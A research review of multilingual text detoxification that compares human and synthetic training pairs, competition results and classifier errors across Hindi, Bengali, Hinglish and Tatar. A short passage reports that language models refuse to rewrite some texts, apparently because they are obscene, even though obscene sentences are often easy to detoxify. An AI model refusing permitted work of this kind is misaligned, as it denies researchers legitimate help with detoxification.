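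Hindi still gained from its 400 pairs, with J rising by 0.029, or about a fifth, from a low base. Dementieva and colleagues attribute this to culture. They argue that swear words resembling English ones survive translation, while others, in Hindi, German, Ukrainian and Amharic, depend on local knowledge. This may be true of Hindi, but the Ukrainian gain they cite is only 0.002. Over all nine languages, translated pairs had a higher average than native ones, 0.291 against 0.282, but that includes English, the language they were translated from. Without English, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.272 for translated pairs and 0.276 for native ones.

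Gaps of this size are weak evidence anyway. In the Spanish part of *MultiParaDetox*, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had the highest J (0.269), compared with 0.224 for the human rewrites, although the paper describes the model's outputs as random text.

The nine-language study's results with GPT-4 complicate the case for fine-tuning. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4 had a J of 0.194 in Hindi, higher than the mBART model trained on native pairs. The team then sorted the pairs in each language into three groups by tone and type of language. For each new sentence, they gave GPT-4 the sentence's group, instructions for detoxifying that kind of text, and a human rewrite of a similar sentence. The Hindi score rose to 0.251, not far below the 0.298 of the human rewrites. Native Hindi pairs may therefore be more useful in a prompt than as training data for a small model.

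That result may overstate the benefit of the new prompt, because the team seems to have formed the groups from all 1,000 pairs in each language, including the 600 in the test set. The prompt also combined an explanation with an example, and the team didn't test them separately, so their separate effects are unknown. In English, J fell from 0.475 to 0.326 with the new prompt.

### BanglaNirTox and its 68,041 Bengali texts

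Bengali has no human-written collection comparable to the Hindi ones. It has *BanglaNirTox*, the corpus in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the neutral versions, which is by far the largest resource for either language. Mohsin and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the corpus proves the importance of language-specific data.

To choose a model, the team labelled 1,000 of the collected texts by hand as explicitly toxic, implicitly toxic or not toxic, and drew a balanced sample from them. It then prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Grok-3 to explain in 15 Bengali words why each text was or wasn't toxic, then label it, then write three different neutral versions.

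The team scored every output on six automatic measures and identified the Pareto frontier, the set of outputs that no other output beats on all six measures at once. Gemini produced top-ranked outputs most often for each of the three kinds of text.

This method favours rewrites that change little. Four of the six measures (content similarity, ROUGE-1, BERTScore and METEOR) reward closeness to another text, and the only text available for comparison at this stage was apparently the toxic original. An unchanged copy would get a perfect score on all four, so it would always stay on the frontier. Gemini may still have been a good choice, but the paper has no human comparison of the three models' rewrites to confirm this.

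Gemini then processed the full collection. One published pair replaces a slur for a group of people with "they" and keeps the complaint that they make a business out of religion. Another turns "these people should be admitted to the Pabna mental hospital" into "their thoughts and actions are very illogical", which loses much more of the original. The corpus also has a "not toxic" label for texts that need no rewrite, such as "What's the rate?" If the 68,041 include such texts, there are fewer real pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many.

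Gemini returned nothing for some highly toxic texts, particularly explicit ones, and the paper doesn't report how many. It also doesn't report what share of the corpus people checked or what error rate they found.

The table lists all ten systems that Mohsin and colleagues tested. The last column multiplies the three component scores. J can differ slightly from this product because it is an average over sentences.

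| System | Style | Similarity | Fluency | Reported J | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| mBART, English pairs translated by Google | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| mBART, English pairs translated by mBART | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| mBART, fine-tuned on BanglaNirTox | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
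| TigerLLM, fine-tuned on BanglaNirTox | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| BanglaLlama, fine-tuned on BanglaNirTox | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| condBERT (swaps toxic words for others) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| mBART, zero-shot | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| TigerLLM, zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The reported J matches the product to within 0.01 in eight rows. The exceptions are the copy and deletion baselines, which change the text least. Averaging over sentences can't explain the mismatch for the copy baseline, because its similarity and fluency are the same for every sentence. Its reported J of 0.32 is therefore probably an error, and the 0.27 for deletion probably comes from the same error.

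With the two baselines corrected, the models fine-tuned on the Bengali corpus, which have a J of 0.21 to 0.22, would score slightly above an unchanged copy of the input instead of well below it. The mBART model trained on Google-translated English pairs still beats every model trained on the Bengali corpus, with a J of 0.35 that is consistent with its component scores. The test texts seem to come from the same Bengali corpus, in which case the models fine-tuned on it also had the advantage of training on similar material.

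Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The fine-tuned models rewrite heavily, as Gemini often did, which lowers their similarity scores, while the model trained on Google-translated data makes light edits. However, that model also has better style accuracy, 0.71 against 0.52 for the same mBART model trained on the new corpus. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that Google's translation may have neutralised some toxicity. But that would have made the training pairs milder, which is why translated data did badly in Russian, and it wouldn't have changed the Bengali sentences that the model had to detoxify.

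The table supports narrower conclusions. Fine-tuning on the corpus helped TigerLLM, raising its score from 0.14 to 0.21. The choice of translation system mattered most. The same English pairs gave a J of 0.35 when Google translated them and 0.12 when mBART did. There are no human ratings of any system's output, so even the ranking of the systems is uncertain.

The only version of the paper appears to be the preprint that Mohsin and colleagues posted in November 2025 and marked as under review. The prompts and labelling guidelines are due in the final version. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a paper on Tatar, already repeats the preprint's conclusion that models fine-tuned on the Bengali corpus outperform both zero-shot prompting and baselines that use translation. The results support the claim about zero-shot prompting, but the claim about translation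 is wrong for the stronger of the two translation baselines.

### Whether synthetic pairs can replace human ones

A disappointing result from one synthetic corpus doesn't settle whether language models can write good training pairs. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes an attempt to have a model carry out all three ParaDetox tasks in English, from rewriting to checking. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o, and they removed the texts it still refused because these might be meaningless or impossible to detoxify. Some probably were, but refusal is a poor test of that. Human annotators skip a sentence when no polite version would keep its meaning, while a model may refuse one because it is obscene, and obscene sentences are often the easiest to detoxify.

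The best evidence comes from *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025), which generated 16,000 pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences, 4,000 each in German, Spanish, French and Russian. The team gave nine open models human-written examples and asked them to detoxify sentences from existing toxicity datasets. They used a classifier to remove refusals and another filter to remove rewrites that weren't much less toxic than the originals. From the rest, they kept those with the highest product of style accuracy and similarity to the original, which screens out both copies and rewrites that have lost the meaning.

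They tested the pairs by fine-tuning mT0-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on either human or synthetic data. They left French out of the comparison because it had no human data.

| J on the TextDetox test set | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-XL, 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
| mT0-XL, 400 synthetic pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| mT0-XL, 4,000 synthetic pairs per language | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
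| Qwen 2.5 32B, ten examples in the prompt | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |

Models trained on synthetic pairs did about as well as those trained on the same number of human pairs in German and Russian, and better in Spanish. With ten times as many synthetic pairs, they did better in all three languages. GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the outputs of the model trained on the full synthetic set in 59% of comparisons and those of the model trained on human pairs in 19%.

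The size of the advantage is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists lower scores for the model trained on human pairs, 0.383 in German and 0.434 in Russian. With those scores, the synthetic pairs would look clearly better even when the datasets are the same size. The scoring also favours the synthetic data, because Moskovskiy and colleagues selected the pairs by style accuracy and similarity and then scored the models on the same two measures. GPT-4o's judgement is more independent, but no people rated the outputs.

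Even so, the results weaken the strictest argument for native data, that people have to write all the training pairs. They support a weaker claim, that some data in the language is useful whether people or a model wrote it. After training on the 4,000 synthetic pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model beat Qwen 2.5, a model ten times its size, in all three languages. In German and Russian, it also did so after training on only 400 human pairs. The synthetic pairs still depended on human writing, since the prompts used to generate them included ten human-written pairs per language. Annotators wrote the ten French pairs for this purpose.

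Work on Hebrew and Italian also supports the case for training data in each language. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* reports that a language model drafted the rewrites for HeDetox, a Hebrew corpus, and people systematically corrected them. It also reports that in Detoxify-IT, an Italian project, even limited fine-tuning in Italian clearly outperformed zero-shot prompting. The same paper misreports the Bengali result, so both accounts are worth checking against the original papers before anyone relies on them.

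No one has yet published a comparison of human and synthetic training pairs in Hindi, although the 400 human pairs it would need are public. Bengali would first need human-written pairs for prompt examples and a test set. Filtering is a harder problem, because the method behind *SynthDetoxM* relies on a toxicity classifier to discard bad rewrites, and the classifier in the Bengali study classified 37% of the original texts as non-toxic. Either many of those texts were harmless, or the classifier misses much of the abuse in Bengali. If it misses abuse, it would also let toxic rewrites into the training data.

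## The case that rewriting skill transfers between languages

If a model could learn to detoxify in some languages and apply the skill in others, Bengali would need far less data of its own. The strongest evidence for such transfer comes from the human ratings of Hindi in TextDetox 2024. One team prompted the "uncensored" 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with ten examples, without fine-tuning it for detoxification. Raters gave it a joint score of 0.864 in English and 0.863 in Hindi. A prompted model can therefore do equally well in both languages, but most of the others in the competition did much worse in Hindi.

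### What the two competitions tested

In 2024, Dementieva and colleagues ran the competition in two phases. In the first phase, teams had training pairs only in English and Russian, and had to apply what their models learned from them to Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Ukrainian. For the final test, the organisers released 400 pairs in every language. Teams could then train on the Hindi pairs or put them in prompts, so a good Hindi score from 2024 may be partly due to Hindi data rather than transfer from other languages.

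For the 2025 edition, Dementieva and colleagues provided 400 training pairs in each of the nine original languages and none in six new ones: French, Hebrew, Hinglish, Italian, Japanese and Tatar. Every language had 600 test sentences. Teams could still make their own training pairs for the new languages, and several did. Bengali was in neither edition.

The Hinglish sentences come from Facebook posts that earlier researchers had labelled as openly or covertly aggressive. The organisers removed posts in Hindi, duplicates and very short posts, which left 4,824 of 9,725. A researcher then went through these until they had found 600 that seemed possible to detoxify. Two native Hindi speakers wrote one neutral version of each post, using 20 expert-checked examples as a guide.

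### What human raters found in 2024

The table compares the human ratings, which decided the final ranking, with the automatic scores for the same systems.

| System | English, human | Hindi, human | English, automatic | Hindi, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.885 | 0.965 | 0.711 | 0.298 |
| Llama 3 70B, ten examples | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.522 | 0.269 |
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.462 | 0.244 |
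| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.194 |
| Kimi, few-shot | 0.907 | 0.340 | 0.408 | 0.158 |
| mT0-large, fine-tuned | 0.691 | 0.873 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| mT0-XL, fine-tuned (SmurfCat) | 0.832 | 0.683 | 0.602 | 0.355 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.470 | 0.653 | 0.447 | 0.105 |
| Unchanged copy | not rated | not rated | 0.061 | 0.035 |

An unchanged copy of a toxic sentence would score higher in the human evaluation than in the automatic one. Raters gave a rewrite 0.5 for style when they found neither text more offensive, so a copy would score about 0.5 overall. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot that came first in English, scored lower than that in Hindi. It removed the toxicity in both languages, but raters said it kept the meaning of 94% of the English sentences and only 36% of the Hindi ones.

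Eight teams prompted a language model in both English and Hindi. Human raters gave them an average score of 0.84 in English and 0.63 in Hindi, and no team scored higher in Hindi. Because raters saw only 100 sentences per language, chance could move any one score by up to about 0.1, but it can't explain the difference between the averages.

The two Llama 3 entries suggest that prompting matters a great deal. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 scored about the same in Hindi as the word-deletion baseline. With ten examples, it came close to the best Hindi system. But the two teams also used different versions of the model, so the examples may not account for the whole difference. Llama 3 also came closer to the human rewrites in English, where it scored 0.02 below them, than in Hindi, where it scored 0.10 below.

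Two fine-tuned models, mT0-large (in the table) and an mT0-XL model, scored higher in Hindi than in English. The mT0-XL model scored 0.840 in Hindi and 0.702 in English. It was trained on pairs in all nine languages, including Hindi. Its result shows that a fairly small model can do well in Hindi with only a few hundred Hindi training pairs plus synthetic pairs, but not that it can do well without Hindi data.

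Human raters and automatic metrics ranked the systems differently. SmurfCat had the best automatic scores in every language but ranked seventh in Hindi when people judged the systems. Its team generated several rewrites of each sentence and kept the one that scored best on style and similarity, which helps with automatic scoring but doesn't guarantee a better rewrite. In English, Kimi scored below the word-deletion baseline on the automatic measure but ranked first with human raters.

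Low automatic scores in Hindi therefore don't always mean poor rewrites. Llama 3 with ten examples scored 0.522 in English and 0.269 in Hindi, although people rated its rewrites equally in both. These scores are close to the 0.52 and 0.25 that El Attar and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1-mini, which looked like strong evidence of a gap between the languages. Their Chinese scores are also very low, as Chinese scores were throughout the 2024 competition, which suggests that the two studies scored outputs similarly. If so, GPT-4.1-mini's Hindi rewrites may be much better than its score suggests, but only human ratings of those rewrites could confirm this.

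### English, Hindi and Hinglish in 2025

The revised automatic metrics of 2025 give much higher scores than those of 2024. Unchanged copies of the same 600 Hindi sentences scored 0.035 in 2024 and 0.417 in 2025. A 2025 score is therefore informative only when compared with this copy baseline.

Dementieva and colleagues used a language model instead of new human ratings to judge style and meaning in 100 sentences per language. They had fine-tuned the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on human ratings from 2024 and earlier, which covered Hindi but not Hinglish.

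MetaDetox and GemDetox were two of the strongest entries. MetaDetox used no fine-tuning. It prompted the language model DeepSeek with a few examples and instructions to reason step by step, generated several rewrites, and chose among them by similarity and toxicity. GemDetox fine-tuned a multilingual model from Google, as Dang and D'Elia (2025) describe in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*. The mT0 baseline is SmurfCat's model from 2024, which had already been trained to detoxify text in the nine original languages.

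| System | English, automatic | Hindi, automatic | Hinglish, automatic | English, LLM judge | Hindi, LLM judge | Hinglish, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.822 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| MetaDetox | 0.742 | 0.629 | 0.481 | 0.893 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| GemDetox | 0.734 | 0.619 | 0.511 | 0.871 | 0.762 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 0.726 | 0.584 | 0.422 | 0.888 | 0.731 | 0.586 |
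| mT0 baseline | 0.727 | 0.627 | 0.351 | 0.843 | 0.751 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.708 | 0.605 | 0.333 | 0.858 | 0.647 | 0.524 |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.688 | 0.549 | 0.251 | 0.893 | 0.609 | 0.411 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.425 | 0.453 | 0.566 | 0.486 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.353 | 0.417 | 0.419 | 0.370 | 0.432 | 0.387 |

MetaDetox had the highest LLM-judge score in both Hindi and Hinglish, which is the best evidence from 2025 that a capable model doesn't need fine-tuning in either. Languages can be compared by how much of the gap between the LLM judge's scores for the unchanged text and the human rewrites a system closes. MetaDetox closes 110% of that gap in English, 94% in Hindi and 71% in Hinglish. GPT-4, given no examples, closes 103%, 57% and 42%.

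The automatic scores are less favourable, with MetaDetox covering 83% of the distance in English, 50% in Hindi and 17% in Hinglish. But human rewrites have an advantage on these metrics, which compare every output with the human rewrite. The true figure for Hindi probably lies between the two results, both of which show a loss relative to English.

The LLM judge's separate scores suggest that stronger models lose meaning in Hindi rather than leaving toxicity in. GPT-4 scored 0.993 for style in English and 0.968 in Hindi, but its similarity fell from 0.963 to 0.785. For o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, similarity fell from 0.995 to 0.747. Mukherjee and colleagues found the opposite problem with GPT-3.5, which edited Hindi too little, but people saw the same loss of meaning in Kimi's Hindi rewrites in 2024. MetaDetox kept much more of the meaning in Hindi, with a similarity of 0.942,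 perhaps because it could discard rewrites that had drifted too far.

A few examples seem to help as well. One team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, a fixed instruction and three examples in each language. The LLM judge scored it above zero-shot GPT-4 in both Hindi (0.731 against 0.647) and Hinglish (0.586 against 0.524). The prompts differed in other ways too, so the examples may not explain the whole gain. But one Bengali speaker could write three examples in a few minutes.

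Dementieva and colleagues were less optimistic. The mT0 baseline beat zero-shot GPT-4 on the average automatic score for the nine original languages, so they concluded that detoxification needs either fine-tuning or "advanced prompting strategies". MetaDetox's results fit the second option. It finished 0.0002 behind GemDetox on the same average and ahead of it when an LLM was the judge.

### Why Hinglish says little about Bengali

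The best systems' scores in Hinglish, which had no official training pairs, suggest that rewriting skill can transfer, but they are weak evidence that it would transfer to Bengali. Hinglish takes its vocabulary from English and Hindi, and teams had training pairs in both. A model that learned to replace an insult in Hindi may recognise the same insult in Hinglish, although the spelling usually changes from Devanagari to Latin letters. Bengali is related to Hindi but has its own vocabulary and script, and no language in the competition overlaps with it the way English and Hindi overlap with Hinglish.

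Even with this advantage, transfer to Hinglish was unreliable. The mT0 baseline was trained on both English and Hindi pairs, yet its automatic score in Hinglish (0.351) was below that of an unchanged copy (0.419), as was GPT-4's (0.333). The LLM judge scored both above the copy. For GPT-4, the two evaluations differ mainly on how well it preserved meaning, with a score of 0.530 from LaBSE, the model behind the automatic similarity score, and 0.750 from the LLM judge. GPT-4 may have respelled or translated Hindi words in a way that LaBSE couldn't match. Without human ratings of the Hinglish outputs, it isn't clear which score is more accurate.

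Some teams tried to improve mT0's weak performance in Hinglish, without much success. Shah, Shah and Kale (2025), in *Team Pratham at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, tried two methods. Adding a handmade list of toxic Hinglish words scored 0.339, and translating sentences into English and back scored 0.323. They describe translation as particularly effective for Hinglish, but it scored lower than the word list, and both scored below the copy baseline.

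Their system also had the highest automatic score in Hindi, 0.631. They call it zero-shot because they did no further training, but the system uses the mT0 baseline, which had already been fine-tuned on Hindi pairs and scored 0.627 on its own. The Hindi score is therefore evidence that a model fine-tuned in Hindi works well in Hindi, and has little bearing on transfer.

Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, started from the same model and created 600 extra training pairs for the new languages by inserting toxic words into template sentences. Their Hinglish score fell to 0.213 and their Hindi score to 0.578. They changed several parts of the system at once, so the artificial pairs may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any synthetic data in a language is better than none.

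### Languages with and without training pairs

These average joint scores for all 15 languages, split into the nine with training pairs and the six without, give a better idea of how much the missing pairs mattered.

| System | With pairs, automatic | Without pairs, automatic | With pairs, LLM judge | Without pairs, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
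| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.609 | 0.812 | 0.691 |
| mT0 baseline | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.768 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.637 | 0.579 | 0.715 | 0.662 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.475 | 0.482 | 0.432 | 0.429 |

All four detoxification systems in the table did worse in the new languages, but missing training data is only one possible reason. GPT-4 used no training pairs in either group, but its automatic score still fell by 0.058, so the new languages were probably harder for other reasons. The mT0 baseline, which had trained on pairs in the first group only, fell by 0.103. The extra loss of 0.045 is a rough estimate of how much those pairs helped mT0, and the same calculation with the LLM judge's scores gives 0.074. Both estimates are modest compared with mT0's lead over the unchanged copy in the trained languages, which is 0.200 on the automatic scores and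 0.336 with the LLM judge.

GPT-4's advantage over mT0 in the new languages, where mT0 has no training pairs, depends on the measure. In the automatic scores, GPT-4's average lead is a negligible 0.007, and mT0 scored higher in Italian, Hinglish and Tatar. With the LLM judge, GPT-4 led in every new language except Tatar. Dementieva and colleagues write that GPT-4 "clearly outperformed" mT0 in these languages, with Italian as the only exception, but their automatic scores don't support this.

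French is the clearest success. GemDetox scored 0.802 in French without any human-written French pairs, but only 0.619 in Hindi with 400 pairs. Copying the input unchanged scored about the same in both languages, so easier test sentences can't explain much of the difference. A model that already knows a language well seems to need few detoxification pairs in it, while 400 pairs can't make up for weaker knowledge of Hindi. But the trained languages also include Spanish, which is closely related to French.

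Hebrew is a closer parallel to Bengali than French or Hinglish because it is related to one of the training languages, Arabic, but has a different script. GemDetox had the best automatic score in Hebrew, at 0.531. An unchanged copy scored 0.425 and the human rewrites scored 0.772, so GemDetox closed less than a third of the gap between them. The LLM judge gave GemDetox a higher score, 0.681, but gave the human rewrites only 0.528. The judge may not be reliable in Hebrew, since it scored most of the systems above native speakers' rewrites.

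### How GemDetox used data from other languages

GemDetox had the highest average score in the automatic evaluation for both groups of languages. Dang and D'Elia started with Gemma 3, an open model that Google says is available in 140 languages. They chose the 12-billion-parameter version because it did as well as the 27-billion one in quick tests. They froze its original weights and trained added weights equal to about 0.55% of the total.

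Their training data began with the 3,600 human-written pairs from the competition. They translated all of these into each of the six new languages, which added 21,600 pairs before filtering. They also used their own model to write neutral versions of toxic sentences from a collection that had none. They removed pairs in which the two sentences were nearly identical, as well as Hinglish pairs containing Devanagari letters. The cleaned data had about 18,000 pairs, including 568 in Hindi and 561 in Hinglish.

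The prompt asked the model to work in four steps:

1. Find the toxic parts of the sentence.
2. Work out what the sentence means.
3. Rewrite it in neutral words.
4. Check that the result is not toxic.

Dang and D'Elia translated these instructions into all 15 languages. For each sentence, they also added a list of its toxic words and three similar sentences with their rewrites, in the same language.

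The model was then trained in three phases, first on all 15 languages, then on only those without official pairs, and finally on its own filtered rewrites. The whole process took about three hours. The table shows the average joint scores on the development set as the system grew.

| Version | Languages with pairs | Languages without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, no examples | 0.562 | 0.514 |
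| Gemma 3 4B, with examples | 0.584 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 3 12B, with examples | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| Four-step instructions added | 0.650 | 0.592 |
| More training data, first round | 0.685 | 0.607 |
| More training data, second round | 0.692 | 0.642 |

The abstract attributes a gain of 0.081 to examples in the prompt, but that figure also includes the change from the 4-billion to the 12-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, examples raised the score by 0.022 in the languages with pairs and lowered it by 0.015 in the others. The four-step instructions added only 0.007. The abstract's figure of 0.088 is the total gain after they were added.

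In the languages without pairs, the larger model brought the biggest improvement, 0.086. The two rounds of extra data added 0.050. Both results support transfer, since no one had to write in the new languages to produce the extra pairs. The paper's text and figure label the later steps slightly differently, so the division between prompting and training is approximate.

From the untrained model to the final version, scores rose from 0.40 to 0.51 for Hinglish, from 0.43 to 0.56 for Tatar and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Hebrew. The initial Hinglish score was slightly below that of an unchanged copy, so the model was of little use there without the added training and prompting. Amharic, which did have 400 human-written pairs, fell from 0.47 to 0.45. Dang and D'Elia don't report separate steps for Hindi, but the final Hindi score of 0.619 was slightly below the mT0 baseline's.

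They also grouped the 15 languages by how much text and other resources each has, and found that the groups explained two-thirds of the variation in scores. GemDetox averages 0.73 in the eight best-resourced languages, 0.67 in the middle group, which includes Hindi, and 0.50 in Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish. This pattern is rough because the lowest group has only three languages. Language family explained almost as much variation, but the two factors overlap because six of the eight best-resourced languages are Indo-European.

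The scores are harder to interpret because it is unclear which reference sentences the team used to choose its outputs. The system generated three rewrites of each test sentence, and Dang and D'Elia write that they kept the one with the highest joint score, calculated with the "available reference neutral sentence". For the new languages, however, the organisers had released only the toxic half of the test set. If the team somehow used the official human rewrites, its scores are too high, but if it used rewrites of similar sentences, the comparison with other teams is fair.

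A manual check of 150 outputs per language found that 6.7% of the Hinglish outputs were still toxic, usually because the original had several insults and the model missed one. In one example, the model changed an obscene description of the country's leaders to "could be better" but kept a milder swear word in the next sentence. In another, it removed several insults but left a threat of public sexual violence, changing only the victim, from the man's sister to his mother. Such an output can earn some credit on an automatic measure of style, though it would be unacceptable on any platform.

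### Newer models in Tatar

The models in the two competitions are now old. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages*, from June 2026, tests more recent ones from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, but only in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Each model got an English instruction with four Tatar examples. The researchers compared them with Tatoxa, their own specialised system, on the 600 competition sentences and 701 new ones.

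| System | Competition sentences | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat (GPT-5.3 in the paper's text) | 0.539 | 0.642 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.579 | 0.585 |

The researchers' conclusion that proprietary models "still do not handle text detoxification effectively" is too strong. In 2025, zero-shot GPT-4 scored 0.468 on the competition sentences, below the 0.510 scored by leaving them unchanged, and the best entry reached 0.617. A year later, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that entry with four examples and no task-specific training. On the new sentences, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.02 of the specialised system. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

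The comparison also favours Tatoxa because it generated 180 rewrites of each sentence and chose one using a toxicity classifier and LaBSE, which are also part of the scoring. The paper describes no such selection for the general models, and nobody rated the outputs by hand. The general models' main weakness was again preserving meaning. On the competition sentences, GPT-5 Chat scored 0.900 for style and only 0.734 for similarity, while Tatoxa scored 0.982 and 0.859.

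Tatoxa is an example of transfer because it beat all the other systems without training on any human-written detoxification pairs in Tatar. The researchers first improved a translation model with ordinary Tatar and Russian sentences, then used it to translate Russian detoxification pairs into Tatar. They discarded translations that had drifted too far from the Russian, which left 38,380 pairs, and trained Tatoxa on 31,218 of them.

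The paper also tests transfer without translation. The researchers trained the mT0 detoxification model further on pairs in one language at a time and tested it on the new Tatar sentences. Training on Tatar pairs gave a score of 0.560, French 0.557, Hinglish 0.536, Hindi 0.502, Russian 0.490 and English 0.479. Training on a mixture of all the languages except Tatar gave 0.542.

They conclude that transfer from other languages falls well short of training in Tatar, but French came within 0.003 of it. They also write that only English, Spanish and Russian failed to improve on the starting model. But elsewhere in the paper, that model scores between 0.535 and 0.537 on the same sentences, so only Tatar, French and the mixture clearly improved on it. The Tatar pairs added just over 0.02. Further training on a few hundred pairs in any language evidently does little for a model that has already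 learned the task. More data from a single foreign language didn't solve the problem either, since scores stopped improving after about 5,000 Russian or 7,000 English examples.

For Bengali, translation is the more promising part of this work. Mohsin and colleagues' best Bengali system also learned from translated pairs, in that case from English. But Tatar has the advantage of borrowing many of its obscene words from Russian, which has one of the largest collections of detoxification pairs. The nearest equivalent for Bengali would be Hindi, which has only 400 public training pairs to translate.

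## How much of the gap comes from the measuring tools

A score gap between two languages can come from the scorer as well as from the rewrites. In TextDetox 2024, people rated Llama 3's outputs equally in English and Hindi when the model was prompted with ten examples, but the automatic joint score was about half as high in Hindi. In the 2024 comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, however, measurement error probably hid part of the gap.

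### A classifier that accepts toxic Hindi

For that comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task and language by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Their toxicity classifier was right 94.8% of the time in English and 70.9% in Hindi, where guessing would be right about half the time. They had no toxicity classifier for Bengali.

The model's ability in Hindi can't explain much of this difference, because the sentiment classifiers, which the team built the same way, were 93.4% accurate in English, 89.3% in Hindi and 87.8% in Bengali. The training data is a likelier cause. The team trained each classifier on the training split of the same dataset, which for Hindi toxicity probably consisted of the machine-translated pairs that had lost some of their toxicity. A classifier trained on "toxic" examples that aren't toxic will accept too much.

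The scores of weak models show the effect. When prompted without examples, BLOOM-7B stayed close to its input in both languages, yet its style accuracy was 8.6 in English and 52.2 in Hindi. Llama-2-7B scored 20.6 in English and 53.2 in Hindi. Hindi scores range from about 52 to 80 and English scores from about 9 to 99, so a 19-point difference covers much more of the range in Hindi.

If a classifier's error rates are known, its scores can be corrected. Here a "positive" is a sentence that the classifier labels non-toxic. The true-positive rate is the share of clean sentences it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of toxic sentences it accepts by mistake. The observed style accuracy includes both kinds:

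observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Mukherjee and colleagues published only the overall accuracy, which doesn't show how the errors divide between clean and toxic sentences. The simplest assumption is that the classifier is equally accurate on both. Its true-positive and false-positive rates would then be 0.948 and 0.052 in English, and 0.709 and 0.291 in Hindi. For zero-shot GPT-3.5, this gives:

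- English: (0.992 − 0.052) / (0.948 − 0.052) = 1.05
- Hindi: (0.802 − 0.291) / (0.709 − 0.291) = 1.22

Both results are impossible, since no system can detoxify more than 100% of its sentences. The English figure is close enough to 100% for a small error to explain it, but the Hindi figure is not. The same assumption implies that BLOOM-7B detoxified 55% of the Hindi sentences and 4% of the English ones, which is implausible for a model that mostly repeated its input. The Hindi classifier must therefore accept toxic sentences more often than it rejects clean ones, and nobody can calculate the true rates without the classifier's full error table.

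It is still possible to set limits. If the classifier's test set had equal numbers of toxic and neutral sentences, as a set of pairs would, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is twice the accuracy minus one, however the errors are split between the two classes. For Hindi, this is 2 × 0.709 − 1 = 0.418. The only remaining unknown is the false-positive rate, and the table shows what different values would imply.

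| Share of toxic Hindi sentences accepted | True rate, BLOOM-7B | True rate, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.291 (symmetric errors) | 0.55 | 1.22 (impossible) |
| 0.384 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.450 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.522 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 therefore detoxified between 67% and 100% of the Hindi sentences. The same calculation for English gives about 100% for GPT-3.5 and about 0% for BLOOM-7B. GPT-3.5 could have done equally well in Hindi only if BLOOM-7B detoxified a third of the Hindi sentences after failing on nearly all the English ones. If BLOOM-7B failed in Hindi too, the true gap between English and Hindi for GPT-3.5 is about 33 points instead of the published 19.

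The lower limit is rough because chance could move it by about 15 points either way with 500 test sentences, and because the calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on model outputs as on its own test set. Some of the Hindi originals may have been only mildly toxic, in which case part of the score for BLOOM-7B's near-copies would be justified. Even so, the classifier's errors do not explain the gap in this study well, because the most plausible correction for them widens it.

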